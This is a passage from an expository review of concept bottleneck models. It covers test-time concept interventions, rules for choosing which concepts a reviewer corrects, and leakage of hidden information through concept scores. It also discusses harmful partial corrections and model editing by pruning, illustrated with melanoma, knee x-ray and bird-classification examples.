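5. After repeating this for every test image, the researchers calculate the accuracy A(b), and then plot it for a range of budgets.

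A(0) is the ordinary task accuracy, and A(k) is the head's accuracy when every concept is correct. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes synthetic benchmarks for CBMs, defines the benefit of interventions as the gain in expected accuracy after the corrections, A(b) − A(0).

Entering a concept's true value can be difficult because the head in many CBMs receives logits, and a concept that is certainly present would have an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues therefore enter the 95th percentile of the logits from the training data for a present concept and the 5th percentile for an absent one. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same rule.

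### Early results on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues ran the test in 2020 on both of their datasets. For the knee x-rays, they corrected the ten concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had most improved the predicted grade on separate validation data. Correcting two concepts lowered the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a grading scale from 0 to 3. Because most of the true concept values came from a single radiologist, Koh and colleagues take this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but they say only careful studies with people could show it.

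For the birds, they corrected related concepts as a group, so one answer about wing colour settled all the wing-colour concepts. They chose the groups at random. The models began with errors between 20% and 24%, which fell substantially only after several groups were corrected.

The effect of corrections depended on how the model was trained. On the knee data, the independently trained model was slightly worse than the other two before any correction (an error of 0.435 against 0.418) but better than both once all ten concepts were correct. Its head was the only one trained on true concept values, which are what corrections supply. A joint model that gave the concepts very little weight in training became slightly worse after corrections.

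The form of the head also mattered. When Koh and colleagues replaced the knee model's three-layer head with a linear one, task and concept accuracy before intervention stayed about the same, but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why. The result is awkward for safety-critical use because the linear head is the one whose arithmetic a reviewer can follow.

### Results from 2026

Researchers still use much the same test. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty meant to keep surplus information out of the concept scores. It corrects groups of concepts in random order and reports that accuracy rises with each added group. *SL-CBM* (2026), which ties concepts more closely to regions of the image, corrects up to 110 concepts on CUB. Its own model gains accuracy, while a post-hoc CBM and one other model lose accuracy.

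Marcou and colleagues try to get more out of each correction. Their model has extra units for information that the concept list lacks, and it treats the logits of concepts and extra units as jointly Gaussian, with covariances that it learns. When a reviewer corrects one concept, the model updates the related ones by the usual rule for Gaussian variables. With two concepts, the rule is

new dots logit = old dots logit + (covariance of streaks and dots ÷ variance of streaks) × change in streaks logit

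If that ratio is 0.4 and a correction raises the streaks logit by 3, the dots logit rises by 1.2. In tests with incomplete concept lists, the model predicted labels better than competing designs and still responded to corrections. However, one correction can now change scores that the reviewer has not checked.

In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the intervention raises the score of every concept that the annotations mark as present. As a control, the researchers shuffled which annotation went with which score, keeping the number of present concepts per image the same. Accuracy was then 53.54% on CUB and 81.08% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, both well below the accuracy after the correct intervention. The gain therefore depended on which scores were raised, not only on how many.

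### Choosing which concept to correct

Correcting randomly chosen concepts is mostly wasted effort, because most of them are already right. The CUB models of Koh and colleagues got about 3% of the 112 concepts wrong, or between three and four per photograph, so twenty concepts picked at random will include fewer than one error on average.

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares random selection with several informed rules for choosing which concepts to correct. Three of these rules can be worked out by hand for the melanoma example. The detector gave streaks 0.2, dots 0.9 and veil 0.1, and the probability of melanoma was 0.35. Suppose the true values are 1, 1 and 0, and the reviewer has time for one correction.

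| Selection rule | Streaks | Dots | Veil | Corrected first | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty: distance of the score from 0.5, smallest first | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Streaks | 0.65 |
| Contribution: score × weight, largest first | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Dots | 0.38 |
| Expected change in the prediction, largest first | 0.043 | 0.008 | 0.040 | Streaks | 0.65 |

For the last rule, the program computes the prediction twice for each concept, once with the concept set to 0 and once with it set to 1. It measures how far each result is from the current prediction using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and weights the two distances by the concept's score. The veil ranks near the top because its weight is so large, even though its score is low.

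If the reviewer makes only one correction and the referral threshold is 0.5, the order of correction determines whether the clinic refers this patient. The contribution rule corrects the dots first, though their score was nearly right already. A random choice corrects the streaks first one time in three. After all three corrections, every rule gives the same probability, 0.62, so the order matters only when the reviewer stops early. The uncertainty rule cannot find errors that the detector makes with confidence. If the detector had scored the streaks 0.02, the rule would have ranked them last.

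On CUB, Shin and colleagues needed 43 corrections to halve the task error when they chose concepts at random, but 12 when they corrected the most uncertain concepts first. When they corrected whole groups of concepts, they needed 11 of the 28 groups with random selection and 7 with the most uncertain first. On SkinCon, a set of skin photographs with concepts annotated by domain experts, the expected-change rule did best, but the advantage over random selection was smaller. In their synthetic data, one rule went from worse than random to the best usable rule when they changed only the number of classes with similar concepts. Letting a batch of images share one correction budget, so that difficult images could receive more corrections, worked better than giving every image the same number.

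Computing time is rarely an obstacle. The expected-change rule evaluates the head 2k + 2 times, or 226 times for 112 concepts, which takes little time compared with an expert's work. The choice of rule also affects how well a published curve predicts results in practice. A dermatologist would probably correct whatever looks wrong to her. The nearest rule in the study corrects the concept with the largest actual error first. It did very well on every dataset, but a program can apply it only if it already has the true values.

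### The simulated reviewer

The standard test assumes that the reviewer has time to check many concepts, never makes a mistake, and gives the same answers as the people who labelled the training data.

The most obvious problem is the time it takes to check concepts. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that a model may have hundreds of concepts and that users generally cannot be expected to verify them all. They also find that correcting only some can make predictions worse. The left end of the curve, with one to three corrections, therefore matters most for a busy clinic, and on CUB it is nearly flat under random selection.

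Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, dropped the assumption that reviewers are certain of their corrections. A reviewer's doubt can change whether a patient is referred in the melanoma example. If she is only fairly sure of the streaks and enters 0.7, the probability of melanoma rises to 0.54 and the clinic refers the patient. If she enters 0.5, it rises to only 0.46 and the clinic does not. Collins and colleagues first simulated such doubt on chest x-rays and on sums of handwritten digits, by moving the true concept values away from 0 and 1. Corrections became much less effective, even when the simulated doubt was slight.

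The researchers then tested corrections from real people. The CUB workers had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and the benefit of a correction depended strongly on the probability that the researchers assigned to "probably". To get finer data, they asked 89 people to rate all 28 groups of concepts for two photographs each, which gave 4,984 answers with probabilities. The models had misclassified about half of the photographs. The participants tended to set small probabilities too low and large ones too high. When the researchers entered these answers as corrections, some changed the model's prediction from a wrong species to the right one, and others did the reverse. Training the models on uncertain labels helped only partly, and too much uncertainty did harm. The participants were crowd workers who rated photographs without working with a model, so the experiment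 tests the quality of their answers and not how they would respond to a model's explanation.

A model could also decide for itself when to ask. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a CBM that can hand individual concepts to a person. For each concept, the training loss approximates the following charge:

- 1 if the model answers and is wrong
- λ if the model defers, plus 1 if the person is wrong

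To keep the average penalty low, the model should defer whenever its own chance of error exceeds λ plus the person's. If the streaks detector errs on 20% of images like this one and λ is 0.1, the model should ask a dermatologist who errs 5% of the time, since 0.20 is more than 0.15, but not one who errs 15% of the time.

In one CUB example, the model deferred five of the 112 concepts to a person, several of them hard to see in the photograph, and the answers corrected its species prediction. Over the whole dataset, however, Pugnana and colleagues found no advantage in deferring concepts to people who might be wrong. They drew the human answers at random, in line with the uncertainty the CUB workers had recorded. Training the model also requires examples of the person's answers, which a clinic would have to collect for its own staff.

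Even an observant and confident reviewer can disagree with the training labels. In CUB experiments, researchers commonly set a concept to 0 if the relevant body part is out of sight. Shin and colleagues did this for photographs in which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so interventions should have changed nothing, but the task error rose to more than seven times its original value. The class-level label for a black tern marks "black wing" as present even when the wings are hidden, so a reviewer who marks it as absent gives the head evidence against the right species.

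### When the true concepts reveal the species

Class-level labels probably also make the CUB curves look better than they should. This is an inference from how the dataset is built, and none of the studies above measures the size of the effect.

Marcou and colleagues treat the CUB list as complete because its 112 class-level values perfectly predict the species. A program that supplies all of them has in effect told the head which species it is. Shin and colleagues found that the error fell to 0% once every concept was correct. Partial corrections also give the head information about the species. In principle, eight yes-or-no answers can single out one of 200 species, since 2⁸ = 256. The CUB concepts are less efficient, but each answer still rules out some species.

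A person looking at the photograph could not supply the same information. In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, the workers' records for each image were enough to identify only 37.5% of the birds. Two other results support this. Shin and colleagues found that interventions reduced the error more with class-level labels than with the original ones, and Collins and colleagues found that corrections worked markedly better with labels pooled over a species than with individual annotators' answers. But pooling also removes honest mistakes, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the extra information.

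Shin and colleagues give the example of black terns in CUB. Most have black underparts, but a few have white ones. The class-level label for all of them is "black", so changing the model's prediction from "white" to "black" for a white-bellied tern helps the model but misdescribes the bird. Koh and colleagues had warned that their CUB results were optimistic because the experiments used class-level labels and assumed that experts make no mistakes.

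The same problem is easier to see in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), which tests a model that describes an image in words and then classifies the description. To test interventions, the researchers used images from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong and added the correct class's top-ranked concept to each description. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points, including a rise from 60.6% to 72.8% on a set of flower photographs. But choosing that concept required already knowing the correct class.

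The knee data are less exposed to this problem because each image has its own labels. But radiologists had assessed most of the concepts only in patients with at least grade 2 arthritis in one knee at some point, and Koh and colleagues entered 0 for everyone else. A "true" value of 0 can therefore reflect a patient's low grades rather than an observation on the x-ray.

SkinCon may be a better guide to medical use. The average error on it was still around 29% with every concept correct. Shin and colleagues suggest this is partly because the concept list is limited, and their results on synthetic data support this. When they hid half of the relevant concepts, the error after full correction was about 13%, compared with zero when they hid none.

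Shuffling the concepts, as in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, would not reveal the problem when concept labels are assigned by class, because it scrambles the pattern that identifies the species along with the meaning of the concepts. A better check is to train a classifier on the true concepts alone, as Marcou and colleagues do. If it is as accurate as the fully corrected model, the accuracy at the end of the curve requires no information from the image. Developers of a clinical model could also take the corrections from experts who see each image without knowing the diagnosis.

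### Which claims a rising curve supports

A rising curve directly supports one of the four claims behind a concept explanation, the claim about corrections. This support is strongest if the curve rises within the first few corrections, the selection rule resembles practice, and a person could have given the labels from the image. The curve is an average over many patients, so some individual corrections may still do harm.

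The curve is weaker evidence that the label follows from the concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga describes intervenability as an operational test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly, and a head that ignored the concept scores would produce a flat curve. But a label can respond to these scores and also depend on an extra channel.

The curve shows very little about grounding, because an intervention overwrites the detector's output. At the right-hand end, the label is f(c) and the detector g no longer affects the concept values. Two melanoma models with the same independently trained head therefore have exactly the same accuracy after full correction, even if the streaks score depends on streaks in one and on a printed mark in the other. If the mark is a poor guide to streaks, the model that relies on it starts lower and has the steeper curve, so a large benefit from interventions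 may indicate a bad detector. A falling curve is more informative. *SL-CBM* attributes the losses of the other two models to concepts they had not learned faithfully. This is plausible for a head that has adapted to its detector's scores, but a missing concept or a mismatch between labels could have the same effect.

The simulation provides no evidence that people decide better, because the program has access to the true values. A dermatologist would first have to notice that the streaks score is wrong.

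## Leakage of hidden information through concept scores

A concept score can contain information beyond the concept it represents. A reviewer who corrects a wrong score may therefore make the diagnosis worse, because the correction also removes that extra information. Many researchers treat this leakage as a defect to remove, while others now argue that a model often needs it to be accurate.

### A score that gives away the diagnosis

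Suppose the melanoma model also scores whether hairs lie across the mole. In this invented clinic, half of the moles are melanomas, half have hairs across them, and hairs are equally common on melanomas and benign moles. Knowing about the hairs therefore does not help with the diagnosis. After joint training, the detector gives these hair scores:

| | Benign | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| No hairs | 0.1 | 0.3 |
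| Hairs | 0.7 | 0.9 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, concept accuracy is 100%. A label head that outputs "melanoma" for 0.3 and 0.9 and "benign" for 0.1 and 0.7 also has a task accuracy of 100%. The reviewer would read 0.3 as slight doubt about whether there are hairs, when it actually encodes the diagnosis. If she replaces it with the true value, 0, the diagnosis is gone. Benign moles and melanomas now look the same to the head, and whatever it outputs, it will be right for half of the patients. (The head has to be non-linear, because the answer alternates as the score rises. A linear head on this score alone could be right for at most 75%.)

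Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures in bits how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. A yes-or-no label that is evenly split has one bit of uncertainty. The true hair concept removes none of it and the hair score removes all of it. This is task leakage:

I(score; Y) > I(concept; Y)

A score can also contain information about another concept, beyond what the two true concepts share:

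I(scoreᵢ; conceptⱼ) > I(conceptᵢ; conceptⱼ)

If the extra 0.2 in the table indicated a blue-whitish veil instead of melanoma, the hair score would leak information about the veil, and correcting the score would erase that information.

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found similar patterns in trained models. Their label was true if at least one of two concepts was present. When they trained both halves of the model jointly with a concept weight λ of 1, the scores for the first concept also varied with the label and the second concept. With λ at 0.01, the distribution of these scores resembled the label's more than the concept's.

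### Measuring the surplus

Parisini and colleagues turn the first inequality into a measure for each concept, the concepts-task leakage score:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(scoreᵢ; Y) − I(conceptᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

Dividing by H(Y), the total uncertainty about the label, keeps the result between 0 and 1. The hair score gets the maximum, (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. A companion measure, the interconcept leakage score, compares the information shared by two scores with the information shared by the two true concepts. The researchers estimate the information from distances between neighbouring data points.

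Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, ask how much the scores add for someone who already knows all the true concepts:

leakage = H(Y | concepts) − H(Y | scores, concepts)

One way to estimate leakage is to train two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true concepts and another that predicts it from the concepts and the scores together. The difference between their average log losses estimates the leakage. For the hair score, the first classifier leaves one bit of uncertainty about the label and the second leaves none.

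The two measures can disagree. CTL is a net amount, so a detector that recognises its concept poorly and also leaks may have a CTL of zero, because the information it loses offsets the information it gains. CTL is also calculated for one score at a time, so it can miss a signal that appears only when two scores are combined. The second measure covers both cases in principle, but it depends on the quality of two fitted classifiers. When Makonnen and colleagues tested it on synthetic data with a controlled leak, the estimates generally fell as the leak got smaller, though a few were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information.

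Both measures also depend on the concept labels. On CUB, the class-level concept labels fully determine the species, so H(Y | concepts) is zero and the second measure cannot exceed zero for any model. But using probes, Saralajew and colleagues found far more species information in CUB scores than in workers' annotations of the same photographs. A developer who measures no leakage should therefore check whether the concept labels themselves reveal the class.

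Researchers disagree on whether rounding the scores to 0 or 1 prevents leakage. Parisini and colleagues count a model with rounded scores and independently trained halves as free of leakage by definition. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that rounded scores also leak, but less. Rounding would remove the leak from the hair score, since 0.1 and 0.3 both become 0. But a detector that overlooked hairs mainly on benign moles would still leak information through its mistakes. Independent training helps because a head fitted to true concept values never learns to use those mistakes.

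### Equal accuracy, unequal leakage

To check their measures against behaviour, Parisini and colleagues define an intervention score:

S_int = accuracy of a new head trained on the true concepts − accuracy of the model's own head after every concept is corrected

The first term is the best that this kind of head can do with these concepts. S_int therefore does not blame leakage for losses that come from a short concept list or an overly simple head. The researchers then looked for pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy but different leakage. These are three such pairs, all from synthetic datasets:

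| Dataset | Type of score and concept weight | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | S_int |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logits, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

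The last model is similar to the invented hair detector. Its concept predictions were already correct, so the corrections only moved scores to exactly 0 or 1, but this cut task accuracy from 100% to about 33%. In each pair, the leakage measures correctly identified the model that leaked more.

S_int can also miss leakage, because it detects leakage only when accuracy falls below what the true concepts could support. It is zero for the hair detector, since a new head trained on the true hair concept would also be right only half the time.

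Across models, CTL correlated with S_int on all eight dataset settings, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84. The correlation was weakest on HAM10K, a collection of skin-lesion images with 18 concepts, where CTL accounts for about a quarter of the variation in S_int. A dermatology clinic therefore could not use CTL to predict with much confidence how a particular model will respond to corrections.

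The same measures point to several causes of leakage. Leakage fell as developers gave the concepts more weight in training, but never to zero. Logits leaked more than probabilities because they leave more room for extra information. Removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. When the true rule was non-linear, a linear head increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons because training pushed the missing part of the rule into the concept scores. A reviewer needs a linear head to check the arithmetic by hand, but using one can make those scores less trustworthy.

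### Why good intervention results do not exclude leakage

Parisini and colleagues compare poor intervention results to a medical test with perfect specificity and poor sensitivity. If accuracy falls when the true concept values replace the predicted scores, the head must have been using something in the scores that the true values lack, but the model may still leak even if accuracy rises.

Setting streaks to 1 in a concept embedding model (CEM) does not overwrite the hidden information, because the head receives all of c⁺, the vector for "present", including anything else it contains about the diagnosis. Training randomly corrects concepts to their true values, so the model can lower its loss by putting more information about the label into whichever vector matches the true value. If it does, corrections will improve the diagnosis partly because they select the vector with more information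 about the label.

Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it in CEMs trained on TabularToy and CUB, but not on dSprites, 3dshapes or HAM10K. They also found that raising the concept weight removed leaked information from the probabilities a reviewer sees, but the hidden vectors contained more information about other concepts. Measuring leakage only in a CEM's displayed probabilities would therefore be misleading.

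### Swapping detectors and label heads

Concept scores can encode leaked information differently from one training run to the next. In each row of the table, the hair detector might give melanomas the higher score in one run and the lower score in another. Both detectors would have perfect concept accuracy, but the head from the first run would misdiagnose every patient if it received scores from the second.

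Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) base a test on this idea in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They train several CBMs independently on the same concept list, connect one model's detector to another's head and measure how much accuracy falls. If the scores measure the concepts they are named after, any detector should work with any head. They first run the test on simple coloured shapes with ten concepts and five classes, where guessing gives 20% accuracy.

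| Concept weight λ | Task accuracy, own detector | Task accuracy, swapped detector | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

The swap exposes the leak clearly, but concept accuracy had also collapsed in this experiment, so an ordinary accuracy check would also have revealed a problem. A leak is harder to detect in a model with perfect concept accuracy, like the last one in the table of Parisini and colleagues. In principle the swap test should catch that large leak, but these experiments do not include such a model.

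On CUB with λ at 1, swapping lowered accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%, and Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude that concept detection there is mostly reliable. The occlusion and localisation results on CUB make that doubtful. All five detectors were trained on the same class-level labels, so they may all have learned the same shortcut, such as recognising the species from the head. Swapping would not reveal a shortcut that every detector shares. The same would be true in a clinic if every detector learned to recognise streaks from the same printed mark. Swapping between models trained on images from different hospitals would be a more demanding test.

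Comparing the detectors can also help a reviewer check a single image. For one photograph, the five detectors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the model named the wrong species. A reviewer who saw that spread would know which concept to check first, whereas with a single detector she might have seen only the high probability of 0.97.

### Whether leakage is always a fault

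Parisini and colleagues illustrate the critics' case with a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the concepts do not cover. If the model learns to encode clues about the spread in the tumour-grade score, a clinician who inspects the score cannot see what drives the recommendation. She also cannot safely correct the score, because changing it changes the treatment for reasons unrelated to the grade. The researchers conclude that if even complex heads cannot predict the label from the true concepts, and no further annotations are available, the task does not suit a concept-based model. They add that CEMs may be unsuitable for high-risk uses.

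Espinosa Zarlenga starts from the same short concept list but concludes that a model restricted to it will be too inaccurate for users to accept. Incomplete lists are normal because annotation is expensive and nobody can name every relevant concept in advance. In an experiment with 22 of the 112 CUB concepts, a leak-free CBM identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73.3% and scored the 22 concepts about equally well.

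The better course, on this view, is to control where the extra information goes. Divide what the head receives into parts Aᵢ, which a correction of concept i overwrites, and a remainder R, which corrections leave alone. With C for the true concepts and X for the image, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainder contains everything in the image that matters for the label and is missing from the concepts.
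- Localisation: I(Y; Aᵢ | all other parts) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | all other concepts). The overwritten part contributes what the true concept would contribute.

In the cancer example, separate units would hold clues about the spread, and the grade score would contain only the grade. A clinician could then correct the grade without changing the rest. The hair score fails the first condition because correcting it erases the information it contains about melanoma.

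To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the task loss computed with every concept set to its true value to the training loss. With a heavy weight on this term, several models that had barely responded to interventions improved with them, including the hybrid with 500 extra units. The hybrid's head also used the concepts much as the leak-free model's head did. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five largest weights for each species, compared with 4.45 between two training runs of the leak-free model and 2.01 between the leak-free model and a hybrid trained without the extra term.

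This is good evidence that leakage need not ruin interventions, but weaker evidence that it leaves inspection intact. The weight comparison covers only the largest individual weights, and 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The accuracy gap of almost 26 points suggests that the unlabelled units decide many of the predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with an incomplete list of concepts also gives only a partial explanation. Its account of the bird or the patient is indeed partial, but a leak-free CBM with a linear head fully explains its own prediction. A reviewer can see everything that model used and notice that something important is missing, whereas with the hybrid she has to trust unlabelled units that she cannot interpret.

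### Corrections that do harm

In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues, with Espinosa Zarlenga among the co-authors, showed that the two conditions are not enough even for interventions. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = average task loss after correcting S − average task loss before any correction

The unlabelled units keep their values throughout. A positive η means correct information from the reviewer made the predictions worse on average. This is called partial harm if S contains only some of the concepts, and endpoint harm if it contains all of them.

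Their Theorem 1 states that this harm can be arbitrarily large while localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The proof builds an example in which the hidden information can be decoded only with the help of the predicted concept. Let C be a listed concept and U a relevant factor missing from the list, each 0 or 1 like a fair coin. The label is a grade:

Y = C + b × U

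where b is greater than 1. The detector predicts C wrongly with a small probability p. The one unlabelled unit, z, does not store U itself. It is 0 if U equals the *predicted* concept and 1 if it differs. The head works out U from the predicted concept and z, and adds up the grade.

Take b = 10 and a patient with C = 1 and U = 0, whose true grade is 1.

1. The detector wrongly predicts 0 for the concept. Since U is also 0, z is 0.
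2. The head decodes U correctly as 0 and predicts grade 0, an error of 1.
3. The reviewer corrects the concept to 1, and z stays at 0.
4. The head still treats z = 0 as "U equals the concept", so it now decodes U as 1 and predicts grade 11, an error of 10.

The average squared error is p before the correction and b² × p after it, so the harm is (b² − 1) × p. With p at 1% and b at 10, the error rises from 0.01 to 1.00, although sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits out of 1. A smaller p brings that shortfall closer to zero, and a larger b can make the harm arbitrarily large.

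The error can be "arbitrarily large" only if the grade has no upper limit. A probability of melanoma can be wrong by at most 1, and in this example corrections change the prediction only for the small share p of patients whose concept was wrong, but for those patients every correction does harm. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that no property of the concept representation alone can guarantee useful interventions, because the outcome also depends on the head. The theorem shows how badly a head can fail after learning to combine the hidden units with mistaken scores.

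### How often harm occurs, and how training reduces it

Verghese and colleagues first trained 10,500 small hybrid models on synthetic data with five listed concepts and two to 15 hidden ones. They tested every possible set of corrections in every order. Without special training, 84% of the correction sequences passed through a state worse than no correction. Endpoint harm and the share of harmful sequences increased as the hidden concepts became more important for the label. The training term that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed tests the model only with every concept corrected. It made full correction beneficial on average, but sequences could still do harm along the way.

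They therefore add a monotonic training objective. For a training image, the program picks a random set of concepts that are already correct and one further concept to correct, and adds this penalty:

max(0, loss after the further correction − loss before it)

If correcting the streaks raises the loss from 0.4 to 0.6, the penalty is 0.2, and if correcting them lowers the loss, the penalty is zero. The penalty can change the unlabelled units and the head but not the concept scores, because training might otherwise reduce the penalty by distorting the scores.

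On CUB, the researchers drew 80 different lists of 50 concepts and trained three hybrid models on each. They used annotations of individual images rather than class-level labels, so the corrections did not reveal the species. They tested 512 random orders of correction on each model.

| Training | Average of the worst partial harm | Sequences with some harm | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-correction term | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.21% |
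| Full-correction term and monotonic objective | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.11% |

After all 50 corrections, average harm was 0.0198 in models trained without either addition and −0.0019 (a slight benefit) in models trained with only the full-correction term.

The percentages of harmful sequences make the harm seem larger than it is, because a sequence counts as harmful if the average loss rises by more than 0.00000001 at any intermediate point. A harm of 0.0054 means that the probability given to the right species falls by about 0.5% of its value, in the geometric average over the test photographs. The monotonic objective removes most of this harm. But an average can hide large losses for a few images, and in a clinic those few patients matter most. Some of the measured harm may also come from crowd workers' mistakes, since their annotations served as the correct values.

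The additional training makes the displayed concept scores slightly less accurate. Their mean squared error was 0.141 without either addition, 0.156 with the full-correction term and 0.146 with both. Verghese and colleagues also note that they corrected concepts in random order, whereas a real reviewer would choose the order.

### What a reviewer can expect from two or three corrections

In a plain CBM with a linear head, the reviewer can calculate exactly how changing a concept score will affect the output. However, the new diagnosis may not be more accurate, even if no score leaks hidden information.

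Suppose a patient with melanoma has a veil and no streaks, but the detector scores streaks at 0.9, dots at 0.8 and veil at 0.3. The logit is −2 + 1.35 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.75, a probability of 0.68, and the clinic refers the patient. The reviewer notices that there are no streaks and sets that score to 0. The probability falls to 0.35 and the clinic no longer refers the patient, because the high streaks score had made up for the low veil score and she corrected only the streaks. Poor results after a few corrections therefore do not prove leakage, and the inference that Parisini and colleagues draw is safer once every concept is correct.

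In a hybrid model, her correction also leaves the unlabelled units unchanged, including any that training has tuned to the mistaken score. In a CEM, it brings in a vector whose contents she cannot see. The monotonic objective makes such corrections less likely to cause harm, but it does not guarantee that a particular correction won't harm her patient.

Before relying on a few corrections, a clinic could ask the developers how often one, two or three corrections, made in an order clinicians choose, turn a right diagnosis into a wrong one. When a correction reverses a decision, the reviewer can also check the remaining concepts with large weights before she accepts the change. In the example, she would then have checked the veil, and setting it to 1 would have raised the probability back to 0.69.

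## Editing concepts to repair the model

When a reviewer corrects a streaks score, she changes one patient's diagnosis. If the model makes the same mistake on the next patient, she has to notice and correct it again. An edit changes the model itself, so it affects all future cases. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) argue in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* that shortcuts learned from biased data call for edits, because correcting single cases leaves the shortcuts in place.

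The same edit can correct a single prediction or permanently change the model. In an example from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, the model classified a photograph as a barbershop because the concept "a sign that says barbershop" was strongly active, although the photograph showed no such sign. Setting the weight between that concept and the class "barbershop" to zero corrected the prediction. Leaving the weight at zero would also affect photographs that do show the sign, so a repair has to be tested on other cases before it becomes permanent.

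### Removing a ruler from the label head

Suppose that doctors at a clinic usually lay a ruler beside a lesion they find suspicious. Most photographs of melanomas then contain a ruler and most photographs of benign moles do not. A CBM with "ruler" on its concept list might learn this label head:

logit = −2.5 + 1.0 × streaks + 0.5 × dots + 1.5 × veil + 3.0 × ruler

The simplest edit, called pruning, sets the weight of 3.0 to zero. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried a version that rescales the remaining positive weights so that their sum stays the same as before:

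new weight = old weight × (1 + sum of removed weights ÷ sum of remaining weights)

Here the factor is 1 + 3.0 ÷ 3.0 = 2, so the weights for streaks, dots and veil become 2.0, 1.0 and 3.0. The table gives the probability of melanoma for three invented patients.

| Patient | Streaks, dots, veil | Original head | Ruler pruned | Pruned and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign mole with ruler | 0.1, 0.2, 0 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
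| Melanoma with ruler | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Melanoma without ruler | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

With a referral threshold of 0.5, pruning removes the false alarm in the first row but makes the clinic miss the melanoma in the second. The head relied on the ruler and gave the medical signs too little weight. Rescaling fixes the problem for these patients, but the factor of 2 comes from arithmetic, not from evidence about how much streaks or a veil should count.

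### The first pruning experiments

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested both edits in 2022 on MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by the context in which an object appears. In each of ten scenarios, one class appeared with a misleading concept in the training photographs but not in the test photographs. For example, all the training photographs of tables might contain a dog. The researchers knew which concept was misleading and removed its weight for that class. For comparison, they fine-tuned the model on photographs from the test setting, which developers often do not have.

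Average accuracy was 65.6% before the edit, 68.6% after pruning, 75.0% after pruning and rescaling, and 85.9% after fine-tuning. Pruning alone lowered accuracy in three of the ten scenarios, but pruning with rescaling never did. The edits helped less in the hybrid model, where accuracy rose from 65.7% to 71.3% with rescaling. The researchers suggest that this model's second predictor, which bypasses the concepts, still held information about the removed concept.

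In a second experiment, thirty volunteers, all machine-learning practitioners or researchers, chose which concepts to remove in nine scenarios each. They saw the classification task, the name of the affected class and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for that class. They were not told which correlation was false, and they saw no accuracy figures until they had finished. Per scenario, they removed an average of 3.65 concepts and took about 34 seconds.

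The researchers compared these choices with removing the same number of the ten concepts at random, and with a greedy procedure that repeatedly removed the concept whose removal raised test accuracy most. The figures are accuracies on the affected class.

| | Post-hoc CBM | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Random pruning | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Pruning by people | 71.9% | 73.6% |
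| Greedy pruning | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 82.4% | 85.6% |

Every participant improved the model on average, but only eight of the 30 improved it in all nine scenarios. The gain depended on the scenario. Where keyboards had appeared with cats, the hybrid model's accuracy on keyboards rose from 52.0% to 78.8%, but where paintings had appeared with lamps, its accuracy on paintings stayed at 64.0%.

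The keyboard scenario also gives a rough idea of the side effects of editing. Overall accuracy across its five classes rose from 76.4% to 81.1%. If the classes were equally large, the other four lost about 0.8 points on average, a small loss in this case.

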